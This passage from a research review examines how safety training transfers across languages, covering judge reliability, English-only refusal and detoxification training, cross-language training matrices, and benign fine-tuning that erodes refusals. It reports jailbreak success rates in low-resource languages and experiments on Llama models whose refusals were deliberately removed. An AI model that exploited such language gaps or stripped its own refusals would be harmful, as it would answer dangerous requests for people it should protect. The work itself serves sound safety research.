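Two of the researchers checked 300 of GPT-5.2's verdicts, 30 in each language. On whether a response was safe, one agreed with GPT-5.2 in 93.2% of cases and the other in 96.6%. Because most responses are safe, two judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.80 and 0.83. In a check of 9,450 responses, GPT-5.2's verdicts matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 95.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5's in 94.0%.

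The three AI judges were not unanimous on 16.0% of Javanese responses, 11.6% of Bengali responses and 9.5% of English responses. Grok's failure rate was about 7 points lower in Javanese than in English, so judging errors that mostly went in one direction could account for much of that gap. They are less likely to explain the 17-point gap between English and Bengali in the non-reasoning versions.

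The choice of judge also changes the overall failure rates. GPT-4o mini's rate was 6.6% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 9.7% with Claude. Gemini also judged it more harshly than GPT-5.2 did, which could mean GPT-5.2 is slightly lenient towards a model from its own family.

Models used as judges sometimes refuse to give a verdict. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to evaluate responses to requests in ten African languages and in English. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to return a verdict for 5% of harmful requests in English and 36% in the African languages. Claude Fable 5 failed on 63% and 71%, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.1% of each. A study that drops the missing verdicts may compare different sets of requests in different languages.

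### Poor text that passes for refusal

Azime and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol as their judge and had it score the safety of each response separately from the quality of its language. A response that avoided harm only because it was incoherent or off-topic did not count as safe. They call such responses "incidental non-assistance" and found many of them in the African languages. These are average scores out of 100 for five of the ten models:

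| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

All ten models had lower safety scores in the African languages than in English. A count of harmful answers alone could give a different ranking, because Llama's incoherent responses would count in its favour. But the two scores are not fully independent, because the rules lower the safety score of an incoherent response. The safety score also covers harmless requests, where a good response is a useful answer. Human reviewers who checked the judge's labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba agreed with at least 87% of them in each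 language.

The same effect appears in models that also process images. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports fewer harmful answers to text requests in several low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, but refusals were also very rare in those low-resource languages. Grok is different because it understood nearly all the requests in the languages Zhang and colleagues checked.

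### What a fair comparison must control

| Source of error | Effect on the apparent failure rate outside English | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Translation loses the harmful meaning | Usually raises it | Native speakers check every request |
| Model misunderstands or writes incoherently | Lowers it | Score comprehension and language quality separately |
| Model refuses too much in the language | Lowers it | Include matching harmless requests |
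| Judge makes more errors in the language | Either | Check verdicts against native speakers in each language |
| Judge returns no verdict | Either | Report missing verdicts and compare the same requests |
| Answers vary from one attempt to the next | Either | Sample several answers per request |

Repeated sampling matters most in low-resource languages, where Zhang and colleagues found that models more often gave a safe response on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next.

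Even accurate translations may not be equally difficult. Dhar and colleagues found that 48% of mathematics problems and 32% of general knowledge questions became significantly harder or easier in translation, after adjusting for each language's overall difficulty. Removing requests whose difficulty changes would make a comparison fairer, but it could also hide real weaknesses that users would encounter, so it is better to report results with and without those requests.

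Studies also need to report each model separately. Across all 61 configurations, English had the highest failure rate of the ten languages, largely because of Grok. A sample with more GPT models and fewer Grok ones could have given Swahili or Javanese the highest rate, with no change in how any model behaved.

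## Experiments that train safety in English and test other languages

Only the developer of a released model knows what safety data went into it. Researchers who do the training themselves avoid this problem. They measure a model's safety in many languages, train it on English safety data alone and measure it again. Any change in Korean must come from the English data, because the added training contained no Korean. They also compare each language with its own earlier score, so a judge that is consistently lenient in Korean distorts the comparison less.

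Dividing the improvement in the target language by the improvement in English gives a simple measure of transfer:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{before}_{\text{target}} - \text{after}_{\text{target}}}{\text{before}_{\text{English}} - \text{after}_{\text{English}}}$$

If the training cuts failures from 80% to 40% in English and from 80% to 70% in Korean, transfer to Korean is 10/40, or 25%.

An experiment that trains safety in English and tests other languages can show that the training changed the model's behaviour in Korean, but not, on its own, why the behaviour changed less in Korean than in Spanish, because the two languages differ in grammar, script and pretraining text.

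### Toxicity training in English

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to make models write less toxic text. Their training data was 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then gave the models about 1,000 openings likely to provoke toxic text in each of 17 languages, including English, and had them write 25 continuations of each. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated every continuation from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations passed 0.5, averaged over the languages:

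| Model | Weights trained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | All | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | All | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | Small adapter | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Small adapter | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Small adapter | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 (8B) | Small adapter | 56.8% | 23.2% |

Toxicity fell less in the larger models, probably because Li and colleagues saved memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training only an adapter, a small set of added weights. The smaller BLOOM model also stayed more toxic when trained this way than when all its weights were trained.

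The training made the text slightly less fluent. For mGPT, perplexity (how poorly another language model predicts the text) rose from 18.7 to 23.7. Part of this rise may not reflect lost fluency, since a polite continuation of an abusive opening is less predictable than an abusive one.

### Sentence retrieval as a predictor

Some languages gained more than others, and Li and colleagues expected the gains to be largest where mGPT represents a language much as it represents English. They measured this with bilingual sentence retrieval, using 200 toxic prompts and their translations. For each Korean prompt, the test looks for the English prompt with the closest internal representation. The answer is correct if that prompt is the translation. Retrieval accuracy is the share of correct answers, averaged over the model's $L$ layers:

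$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\text{correct matches at layer } \ell}{200}$$

Random guessing would score 0.5%. A high score requires translations to be closer to their originals than the 199 other prompts are, so a model can't get one just by giving all sentences similar representations. Similar representations would raise average cosine similarity, unless the researcher corrects for this.

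For mGPT, retrieval accuracy correlated with the percentage fall in toxicity (r = 0.73). The correlations for three other models were 0.59, 0.66 and 0.78. With 16 languages besides English, the 95% interval for mGPT's correlation is about 0.37 to 0.90, so the relationship is probably real but its strength is uncertain.

A developer could use retrieval accuracy to guess where English training will work poorly, since measuring it requires only translated prompts and no safety training. It can't be used to tell which of the four explanations is right, because more text, similar grammar, a common script or shared tokens could all raise it. Retrieval accuracy may not cause transfer either, since better alignment between English and German brought hardly any extra transfer in the pretraining experiment by von Rad and colleagues.

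### What Czech shows about data share

Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, French, Dutch, Swedish and German gained most in mGPT. They share the Latin alphabet, basic word order and many related words with English. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech gained least. Li and colleagues point out that these four are less similar to English and also had fewer pretraining tokens than any of the other 13 languages. Either difference could explain their small gains.

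Czech helps to separate the effects of typological distance and data share. It is Indo-European, uses the Latin alphabet and usually puts the verb before the object. Japanese has none of these features, and Chinese has only the word order, but both gained more than Czech. So did Polish, a close relative of Czech with the same alphabet, similar grammar and more text in mGPT's pretraining data. Typology and script would predict a larger gain for Czech than for Japanese, and similar gains for Czech and Polish. Data share correctly predicts that Czech would gain the least of the four.

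This pattern appears only with the token counts for mGPT's own training data. Czech has a larger share of Common Crawl than Indonesian, Korean, Arabic or Hindi, so it would not be among the bottom four by that measure.

Data share explains the top of the ranking less well. Dutch and Swedish have much less text on the web than Russian, Chinese or Japanese, yet they were in the group that gained most. A shortage of text may limit transfer to some languages, while similarity to English may help among languages the model handles reasonably well. This is a tentative reading of one small model's results.

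### Comparing the factors directly

*Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* compares the explanations most directly. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández trained four models that had already been tuned to follow instructions, and the base versions of two of them. To reduce toxicity, they used DPO on the same kind of English data as Li and colleagues. They scored each model by its most toxic continuation of each opening, averaged over all openings. In languages other than English, this score fell from 0.54 to 0.32 for Aya 23, from 0.47 to 0.28 for Aya Expanse, from 0.54 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 Instruct and from 0.48 to 0.44 for Gemma 2 9B IT.

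They also used supervised fine-tuning to reduce the models' social bias, training them on English sentences in which annotators had changed the gender, race or age of the people described. The test, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model gives a stereotypical sentence a higher probability than a near-identical one that contradicts the stereotype.

For each model, Neplenbroek and colleagues correlated the change in toxicity or bias with properties of the target language. They took similarity to English in family, geography and syntax from URIEL. They also measured subword overlap, the similarity of sentence representations and the language's share of Common Crawl. For the two Aya models, they added the language's share of the Aya Collection, the instruction data used to train them.

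A negative number means that toxicity or bias fell more in languages with a higher value of the factor:

| Model | Common Crawl share | Subword overlap | Sentence similarity | Family | Syntax | Geography | Instruction data share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxicity, 16 languages** | | | | | | | |
| Aya 23 | −0.12 | −0.35 | −0.28 | −0.32 | −0.01 | −0.29 | −0.10 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.47 | −0.30 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
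| Gemma 2 9B IT | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.22 | −0.12 | −0.25 | −0.14 | – |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −0.40 | −0.29 | −0.20 | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.36 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B (base) | −0.60 | −0.59 | −0.67 | −0.31 | −0.57 | −0.46 | – |
| Llama 3.1 (base) | −0.44 | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.19 | −0.09 | 0.15 | – |
| **Bias, 8 languages** | | | | | | | |
| Aya 23 | −0.40 | −0.24 | −0.43 | −0.42 | −0.38 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| Aya Expanse | −0.52 | −0.07 | −0.32 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.05 | −0.35 |
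| Gemma 2 9B IT | 0.40 | −0.64 | 0.36 | −0.28 | −0.33 | −0.45 | – |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −0.17 | 0.12 | 0.21 | −0.11 | −0.05 | 0.31 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B (base) | 0.38 | −0.69 | 0.29 | −0.38 | −0.40 | −0.52 | – |
| Llama 3.1 (base) | −0.55 | −0.24 | 0.00 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.10 | – |

Neplenbroek and colleagues report no significant correlation for any typological measure. For toxicity, they report significant correlations with Common Crawl share in all four models outside the Aya family, and conclude that the amount of pretraining data best explains the differences between languages.

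The reported significance does not fit the number of languages. With 16 languages, a correlation has to exceed about 0.62 in absolute value to reach the paper's threshold of p < 0.01, and only one value in the table does (−0.67, for sentence similarity in the base Gemma model). The paper counts the −0.30 for data share in Gemma 2 9B IT as significant, although a correlation of that size would need more than 70 languages to reach the threshold. It does not count the stronger correlation of −0.57 for syntax in the base model.

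The threshold for significance at the usual 5% level is 0.50 for toxicity and 0.71 for bias. None of the bias correlations reaches it. In the base Gemma model only, the toxicity correlations with syntax, subword overlap, sentence similarity and data share do. These four values are too close together to favour one factor over the others.

Data share still has the strongest average correlation with the fall in toxicity across the six models, at −0.30. Language family is close behind at −0.25, and the other factors in the first six columns average between −0.14 and −0.17. The results therefore favour data share somewhat, but they don't rule out an effect of typological distance.

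The Aya models may differ because their developer deliberately trained them on 23 languages, including 15 of the 16 in the toxicity test. A language's share of Common Crawl is therefore a poor guide to how well they handle it. Even a language's share of the instruction data did not predict their gains, perhaps because the models handled all 15 languages well enough.

Neplenbroek and colleagues measured the absolute fall in toxicity, while Li and colleagues measured the percentage fall. The difference matters because toxicity had further to fall in English. Before training, Aya 23's toxicity score was 0.74 in English and averaged 0.54 in the other languages. If models also start out more toxic in other languages with plentiful text, data share will correlate with the absolute fall even if toxicity falls by the same percentage in every language.

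Sentence similarity was a good predictor in Li and colleagues' study but not in Neplenbroek and colleagues', possibly because the latter used average cosine similarity instead of retrieval accuracy. Dutch was also in the group with the largest gains when Li and colleagues tested mGPT, but it improved little in Neplenbroek and colleagues' study. Dutch is close to English and has plenty of text, so neither typology nor data share would predict the poor result.

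### Refusal training in English

English training has worked less well for refusals. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on English data about helpful and harmless answers. They then tested it on translated harmful requests in ten languages. Their harmful rate leaves out irrelevant responses and gives the share of the rest that were harmful:

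| Language | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 43% | 60% |
| Chinese | 76% | 68% | 74% |
| Spanish | 79% | 73% | 68% |
| Portuguese | 76% | 68% | 67% |
| French | 70% | 76% | 72% |
| Average of five low-resource languages | 80.4% | 79.6% | 79.2% |

The low-resource languages were Halh Mongolian, Kamba, Igbo, Hausa and Urdu. The paper reports their average after fine-tuning as 81.6%, but its figures for the five languages average 79.6%.

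Shen and colleagues describe English training as helping high-resource languages but not low-resource ones, although most of the high-resource gain was in English. Fine-tuning cut the harmful rate by 43 points in English and by an average of 4 points in the other four high-resource languages, or 9% of the English reduction. In the low-resource languages, the reduction was 2% of the English one. Refusals hardly carried over even to languages that have plenty of text and are closely related to English, and results in French got worse. Chinese improved as much as Portuguese after fine-tuning but much less after RLHF, so the results don't settle whether distance matters.

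Small differences in this table may be due to chance. The base model often failed to follow requests, and after English fine-tuning only 45% of its English responses and 24% of its responses in low-resource languages were relevant. Each harmful rate is therefore based on a minority of the responses.

Shen and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is a shortage of pretraining text. They translated the safety data into all ten languages, so each had the same amount, and fine-tuned the model on all of it. The rate of harmful responses fell by 20 percentage points in the high-resource languages but by only 10 in the low-resource ones. Fine-tuning on Kamba alone did not help even in Kamba, where the rate rose from 74% to 75%. Their RLHF reward model picked the better of two answers 63% of the time in high-resource languages but did no better than guessing in low-resource ones, at 49%.

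Poor machine translation could have produced the same results. If the Kamba training data was full of errors, a model would learn little from it no matter how much Kamba it had seen in pretraining.

Shen and colleagues also tested the effect of pretraining by repeating the ten-language fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both low-resource and high-resource languages. The extra text may have helped a little in both groups, but it did not narrow the gap between them, which a shortage of text was supposed to explain.

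### Later experiments

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, trained three newer models on 802 harmful requests paired with refusals. They updated less than 0.6% of the weights, choosing those most involved in English refusals. They compared English data alone with English data plus translations, using the 315 requests from Deng and colleagues as one of their tests. These are average attack success rates over English and several other languages:

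| Model | Before | After English data only | After English and translated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.9% | 21.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9% | 23.5% | 1.6% |

English data helped Llama considerably, made little difference to Qwen and made Gemma worse. On another set of requests, Gemma's rate rose from 7.8% to 42.9%. But *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), which tested a related method, reports a rate of only 1.2% for Gemma on the same set after training on high-resource data alone. The outcome evidently depends heavily on the details of training, so a single failed experiment is weak evidence that refusals cannot transfer.

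Safety training may also transfer more easily when it starts from models that have lost their refusals. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), English-only training on such models brought attack success rates below 5% across European languages.

Refusals can also transfer well when the training covers many languages. Neuwinger and colleagues trained small models on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages and tested them in 60. The models improved almost as much in the 16 languages without training data as in the other 44. This suggests that a model can learn to refuse in a way that does not depend on the language of the request, but that English examples alone may not be enough to teach it.

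Detoxification training doesn't always transfer either. In *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Aya Expanse on 300 non-toxic English sentences. Average toxicity across seven languages rose by 2 points on a 100-point scale, mostly because of a 13-point rise in Russian. It also rose by 1.4 points in English, so there was no English improvement to transfer. Neplenbroek and colleagues likewise found that supervised fine-tuning on non-toxic text increased toxicity, even when they used the preferred continuations from their DPO data. DPO with the same continuations reduced toxicity, probably because it also teaches the model what to avoid.

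*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that safety transfer is unreliable, especially to low-resource languages and those with complex word forms.

### Why toxicity may transfer more easily than refusal

Training can reduce toxicity just by making certain kinds of words less likely. Li and colleagues found that mGPT uses some of the same neurons to produce toxic words in many languages. Using English data, they identified 36 such neurons out of 196,608. Turning these down by hand cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO training had also made them less active in every language. English training can therefore suppress toxic Spanish without teaching the model anything new about Spanish.

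Refusal requires more, because it depends on the model detecting harm in the request. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a study of the internal features of Alibaba's Qwen models, describes refusal training as linking the model's existing concept of harm to an action. If a request in Kamba does not activate that concept strongly enough, the link has no effect. Harmful requests also often contain weaker clues than the toxicity test does. About 40% of the test's openings contain toxic words, while a request for help with fraud may use only ordinary ones.

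*Qwen-Scope* reports that features found in English identified toxic text well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. A lack of training text is unlikely to explain the Chinese result, since Alibaba, which develops Qwen, is a Chinese company and has every reason to train on plenty of Chinese text. Distance from English is a better explanation, although the Chinese examples may also have been harder to classify.

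The experiments also differ in ways that exaggerate the contrast between toxicity and refusal. Toxicity scores pick up partial improvements that refusal tests can miss. Li and colleagues used DPO, while Shen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The toxicity tests were also limited to languages that Perspective API supports, which have a fair amount of text, so they left out languages like Kamba and Igbo. The choice of languages can't fully explain the contrast, because Shen and colleagues found little transfer even to Spanish and French. A fairer comparison would train one model with DPO on both tasks and test it in the same languages.

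## Experiments that change the training language

Changing the language used for safety training helps to separate typological distance from data share. If a researcher trains one copy of a model in Polish and another in English, then tests both in Czech, both copies were pretrained on the same amount of Czech text. Any flaws in the Czech requests or in how a judge scores Czech answers are also the same for both.

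Training in one language and testing in another, for every pair of languages, gives a matrix with a row for each training language and a column for each test language. If relatedness matters most, the lowest failure rates in the Czech column should come from training in Polish or Slovak. If some languages are better to train in regardless of the test language, the same few training languages should give the lowest failure rates in every column.

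### Refusal training in 12 European languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani built such a matrix in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, using RefusEU, a dataset they created for the purpose. It has 2,889 training pairs in each of 12 languages. Each pair contains a harmful request, a refusal as the preferred answer and a compliant answer as the rejected one. They started from a Llama 8B model whose weights had already been edited to remove its refusals, trained a separate copy with DPO in each language, and tested every copy on 1,400 harmful requests per language. Two guard models judged the answers, and GPT-4o mini decided when they disagreed.

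Averaging the rows of the matrix shows how good each language was as a source:

| Training language | Failure rate, average of the other 11 languages | Failure rate in the training language | Failure rate in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| French | 3.7% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| German | 6.2% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Polish | 8.6% | 3.4% | 12.0% |
| Czech | 8.9% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Spanish | 8.9% | 0.8% | 6.6% |
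| Italian | 11.4% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| Slovenian | 11.6% | 1.6% | 18.2% |
| Slovak | 11.7% | 5.0% | 17.6% |
| Portuguese | 12.1% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Lithuanian | 16.0% | 5.0% | 26.6% |
| Latvian | 22.0% | 8.1% | 35.0% |

Training in every source language helped. Before training, the model gave harmful answers to about 60% of requests in the 11 languages other than Latvian, so even Latvian training removed well over half of the failures. English training worked better than training in the language itself for seven of the other 11 languages. In Portuguese, for example, the failure rate was 0.4% after English training and 4.9% after Portuguese training.

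The ranking only loosely follows the amount of text in each language. Lithuanian and Latvian, which have the least text of the 12 languages, were the worst sources, and English was the best. But Polish and Czech, which Krasnodębska and colleagues class as low-resource, were better sources than Italian and Portuguese, which they class as high-resource.

Some of the differences may come from the quality of the training data. Language models wrote the requests separately in each language, so the Latvian pairs may be less well written than the English ones. A manual check of 100 examples per language would not have caught this, because the reviewer read machine translations into English.

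The results for individual language pairs are also noisy. After training in Italian, the failure rate was 25.3% in Slovak and 7.6% in Czech. After training in Portuguese, it was 23.7% in Slovak and 7.8% in Czech. Czech and Slovak speakers largely understand each other, so typology can hardly explain a threefold gap. With 1,400 requests, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, but each language had just one training run, and another run might have given different results.

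### Do related languages transfer better?

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety transfers more effectively between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. Their evidence is that the two languages in each pair have similar failure rates across the training runs. A summary of the project by NASK, the Polish research institute where two of them work, also describes the rates as strongly correlated.

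Failure rates in Polish and Czech rise and fall together across source languages, but so do the rates in less closely related pairs. Without the runs trained on either language of the pair, the correlation across the other ten sources is 0.95 for Polish and Czech and 0.96 for Polish and Spanish. This is because some sources are good for nearly every target and others are bad for nearly every target. Similar failure rates therefore don't show that Polish is a good source for Czech.

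Comparing the sources within each column is a more direct test. Excluding training in the target language itself, the best source for each of the 12 targets was either English or French. French was the best source for Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, ahead of every Slavic language. English was a better source than Spanish for Portuguese (0.4% against 1.9%) and a much better source than Latvian for Lithuanian (3.4% against 18.0%).

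Relatedness could still help a little, since a mediocre source might do better than usual on its relatives. To check this, one can estimate the failure rate that a source and a target would produce together if relatedness made no difference:

$$\text{expected rate} = \text{source average} + \text{target average} - \text{overall average}$$

The source averages are in the table above, and the target averages are calculated the same way for each column. The overall average is 10.3%. Lithuanian averages 16.0% as a source and Latvian averages 17.6% as a target, so the expected rate for a model trained in Lithuanian and tested in Latvian is 16.0 + 17.6 − 10.3, or 23.3%. The observed rate was 13.8%.

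| Source and target | Observed | Expected | After English training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian to Latvian | 13.8% | 23.3% | 6.2% |
| Latvian to Lithuanian | 18.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| Portuguese to Spanish | 2.1% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| Spanish to Portuguese | 1.9% | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Czech to Polish | 3.9% | 8.6% | 2.0% |
| Polish to Czech | 5.6% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| Slovak to Slovenian | 17.1% | 11.3% | 2.1% |
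| French to Italian | 13.4% | 3.8% | 2.9% |

The choice of source language mattered far more than whether it was related to the target. Source averages differ by up to 19 points, while across all 28 pairs from the same branch (Germanic, Romance, Slavic or Baltic), the observed rate was on average only 1.6 points below the expected one. Without the two Baltic pairs, that advantage shrinks to 1.0 point. Relatedness seems to have helped most in the Baltic languages. Lithuanian was the second-worst source overall, yet for Latvian it beat every source except English and French.

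### Replies in the wrong language

The 8B models often stopped replying in the language of the request. After English training, only 23% of replies to Slovak requests were in Slovak, and 41% of replies to Czech requests were in Czech. The rest were most likely in English. A refusal in English still counts as safe, so a model could score well on Slovak requests by treating them as English ones.

Switching language did not make a reply safe, though. After French training, 3% of replies to Slovenian requests were in Slovenian, and 1.4% of all the replies were harmful. After Lithuanian training, 5% of replies to Polish requests were in Polish, but 20.3% of all the replies were harmful. The two models differed similarly in English, where the one trained in French failed 1.1% of the time and the one trained in Lithuanian 26.6%. Many cells in the matrix may therefore reflect how well training in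 the source language restored refusals in English, rather than how well it taught the model to refuse in Slovenian or Polish. This would favour English as a source language and hide some of the benefit of training in a related language.

The experiment also measures how a model relearns to refuse, which may be easier than learning to refuse for the first time. Meta had already given Llama safety training in several languages, and removing the refusals may not have erased everything the model learned from it. The paper links its 8B starting model to a community release called NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, so that model may differ from Meta's in other ways besides its refusals.

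Krasnodębska and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal. The preferred answer in every training pair is a refusal, so a model could lower its loss by refusing everything. Scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge hardly changed, but that test doesn't measure whether the model now refuses ordinary requests.

### One language or a mixture

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained on mixtures of languages, using both the 8B model and a 70B model with its refusals removed. These are average failure rates over the 12 languages:

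| Training data | Pairs | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.4% | 67.9% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Meta's own model, refusals intact | – | 10.3% | 3.0% |

In the paper's results, the balanced mixture of all 12 languages gave the lowest failure rates only for the 70B model, although the paper's text claims this for both sizes and NASK repeats the claim. At 8B, the balanced mixture was the worst of the four, and English alone did better with a twelfth of the data. English alone also did better on RTP-LX, a separate toxicity benchmark, where the 8B averages were 1.0% for English and 2.2% for the balanced mixture.

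The language of the replies may explain the difference between the two model sizes. The 70B model nearly always answered in the language of the request, so it could not rely on English refusals. After English-only training, it failed 1.2% of the time in the six high-resource languages but 9.1% in the other six, including 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. Training on the balanced mixture reduced the Slovenian rate to 1.5%. This is the clearest evidence in the study that English training alone is not enough, although the mixture also contained 12 times as many examples. To separate the effect of language variety from that of quantity, the mixture would need to have the same number of examples as the English set.

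The gaps between languages were already large in Meta's original models, before anyone removed the refusals. The 8B model failed on 33.7% of requests in Slovenian and 34.6% in Latvian, but on only 3.6% in Portuguese. Meta lists Portuguese among the languages that Llama 3.1 supports, but not Slovenian or Latvian, so the gap could come from Meta's safety training as well as from the amount of pretraining text. Language family explains the gap less well. Polish is Slavic like Slovenian, and Meta doesn't list it either, but the model failed on only 2.3% of Polish requests. The exact figures are uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 13.2% for Polish and 29.5% for Slovenian.

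Refusals learned from a mixture of European languages can carry over to much more distant languages. Neuwinger and colleagues used the 315 requests from Deng and colleagues to test a published Llama 8B model trained on RefusEU. Its failure rate across nine languages other than English, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, rounded to 0.0%, compared with 3.3% for Meta's model. They did not report how often it refused harmless requests, so the low failure rate could again be partly due to over-refusal.

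Their own training in 44 languages, which included harmless requests, offers a better test of relatedness, because some of the 16 held-out languages have relatives among the 44 while others have none. The table shows failure rates on translated requests before and after training for Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model:

| Held-out language | Relatives in the training data | Llama | Apertus |
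|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnian | Croatian, Serbian | 20.1% → 1.7% | 10.1% → 0.9% |
| Basque | None | 29.2% → 1.5% | 13.7% → 1.7% |
| Georgian | None | 21.3% → 2.2% | 13.7% → 1.3% |
| Zulu | Swahili | 26.9% → 6.4% | 12.4% → 9.7% |

Basque and Georgian have no known relatives among the training languages, yet they ended up almost as safe as Bosnian. Zulu improved least in Apertus and still had the highest failure rate in both models, even though the training data included Swahili, another Bantu language. Hausa, which also has little pretraining text, had the next highest failure rate in both, at 3.6% in Llama and 6.9% in Apertus. A shortage of pretraining text seems to explain these results better than a lack of related training languages does, but the evidence is only suggestive because the held-out group had so few languages with little text.

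### Harmless training data in different languages

The choice of language also matters when training has nothing to do with safety. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this effect depends on the language of the data. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 1,000 harmless prompts with answers and translate them into eight languages, then fine-tuned six small models on each language separately. They sent each fine-tuned model 440 harmful requests in English and in its training language.

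Google's Gemma-3-1B complied with 30.2% of the English requests before further training and 65.5% after training on harmless English data. When the training data was in Portuguese instead, it complied with 72.0%, and when it was in Hindi, 76.8%, even though Hindi is further from English and uses a different script. If the damage spread more easily between similar languages, English data should have weakened English refusals the most.

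Other models behaved differently. Gemma-3-4B hardly changed in English after English training, but after Portuguese training it complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as before. Hindi training made Llama-3.2-1B comply more often in English and less often in Hindi.

Hawkins and colleagues also compared these changes with the resource classes of Joshi and colleagues. When models were tested in their training language, compliance rose more for better-resourced languages in Llama-3.2-1B (rank correlation 0.84, p = 0.005) and Gemma-3-1B (0.70, p = 0.035). The correlations for the other four models were not significant, nor were those for any of the six models when tested in English. Neither significant result would remain so after a strict correction for 12 correlations, which would require a p-value below about 0.004. They also did not test, for example, a Spanish-trained model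 in Portuguese, so their results cannot be used to compare related training languages with unrelated ones.

### Hate-speech detection in 14 languages

In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, relatedness between languages looks much more important. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber trained Llama 3 8B to label social media posts as hateful or not, with a separate model for each of 14 languages from several families, and tested every model in all 14. They repeated the experiment with two 4-billion-parameter Gemma models.

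They scored the models with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of posts labelled hateful that really are) and recall $R$ (the share of hateful posts the model finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

They calculated it for the hateful and the non-hateful posts and averaged the two, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Then they compared the scores for the 182 pairs of different languages with three properties of each pair:

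| Property | Rank correlation with F1 |
|---|---|
| Linguistic similarity (URIEL) | 0.46 |
| Overlap in the years the posts came from | 0.35 |
| Difference in the amount of hateful training data | −0.19 |

Linguistic similarity was the strongest of the three predictors, but Bokaei and colleagues did not test pretraining data share, script or subword overlap. They also correlated each predictor separately, without holding the others constant. The English, French, Spanish and German posts came from the same research project and years (2016 to 2023), so transfer among these languages may be high partly because the datasets are alike.

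English was again the best source on average. In Gemma 3's matrix, English-trained models scored 59.5 on the other 13 languages, ahead of Urdu (55.5) and Turkish (54.8), and Malay came last with 44.5. But the best source for a particular target was usually not English:

| Target | Best other source | Score | Score with English as source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Urdu | 82 | 60 |
| Bengali | Urdu | 76 | 55 |
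| Malay | Indonesian | 75 | 47 |
| Indonesian | Arabic | 79 | 51 |
| Persian | Arabic and Indonesian | 73 | 55 |
| Korean | Chinese | 71 | 53 |
| Chinese | Korean | 68 | 55 |
| French | English | 77 | 77 |

Some of these results come from closely related languages. Hindi and Urdu share most of their grammar and everyday vocabulary. Training on Urdu even gave better results on Hindi posts than training on Hindi did (82 against 75), although the Hindi training set was smaller. A shared script cannot explain this transfer, because the Urdu posts were in the Latin alphabet and the Hindi posts were in Devanagari.

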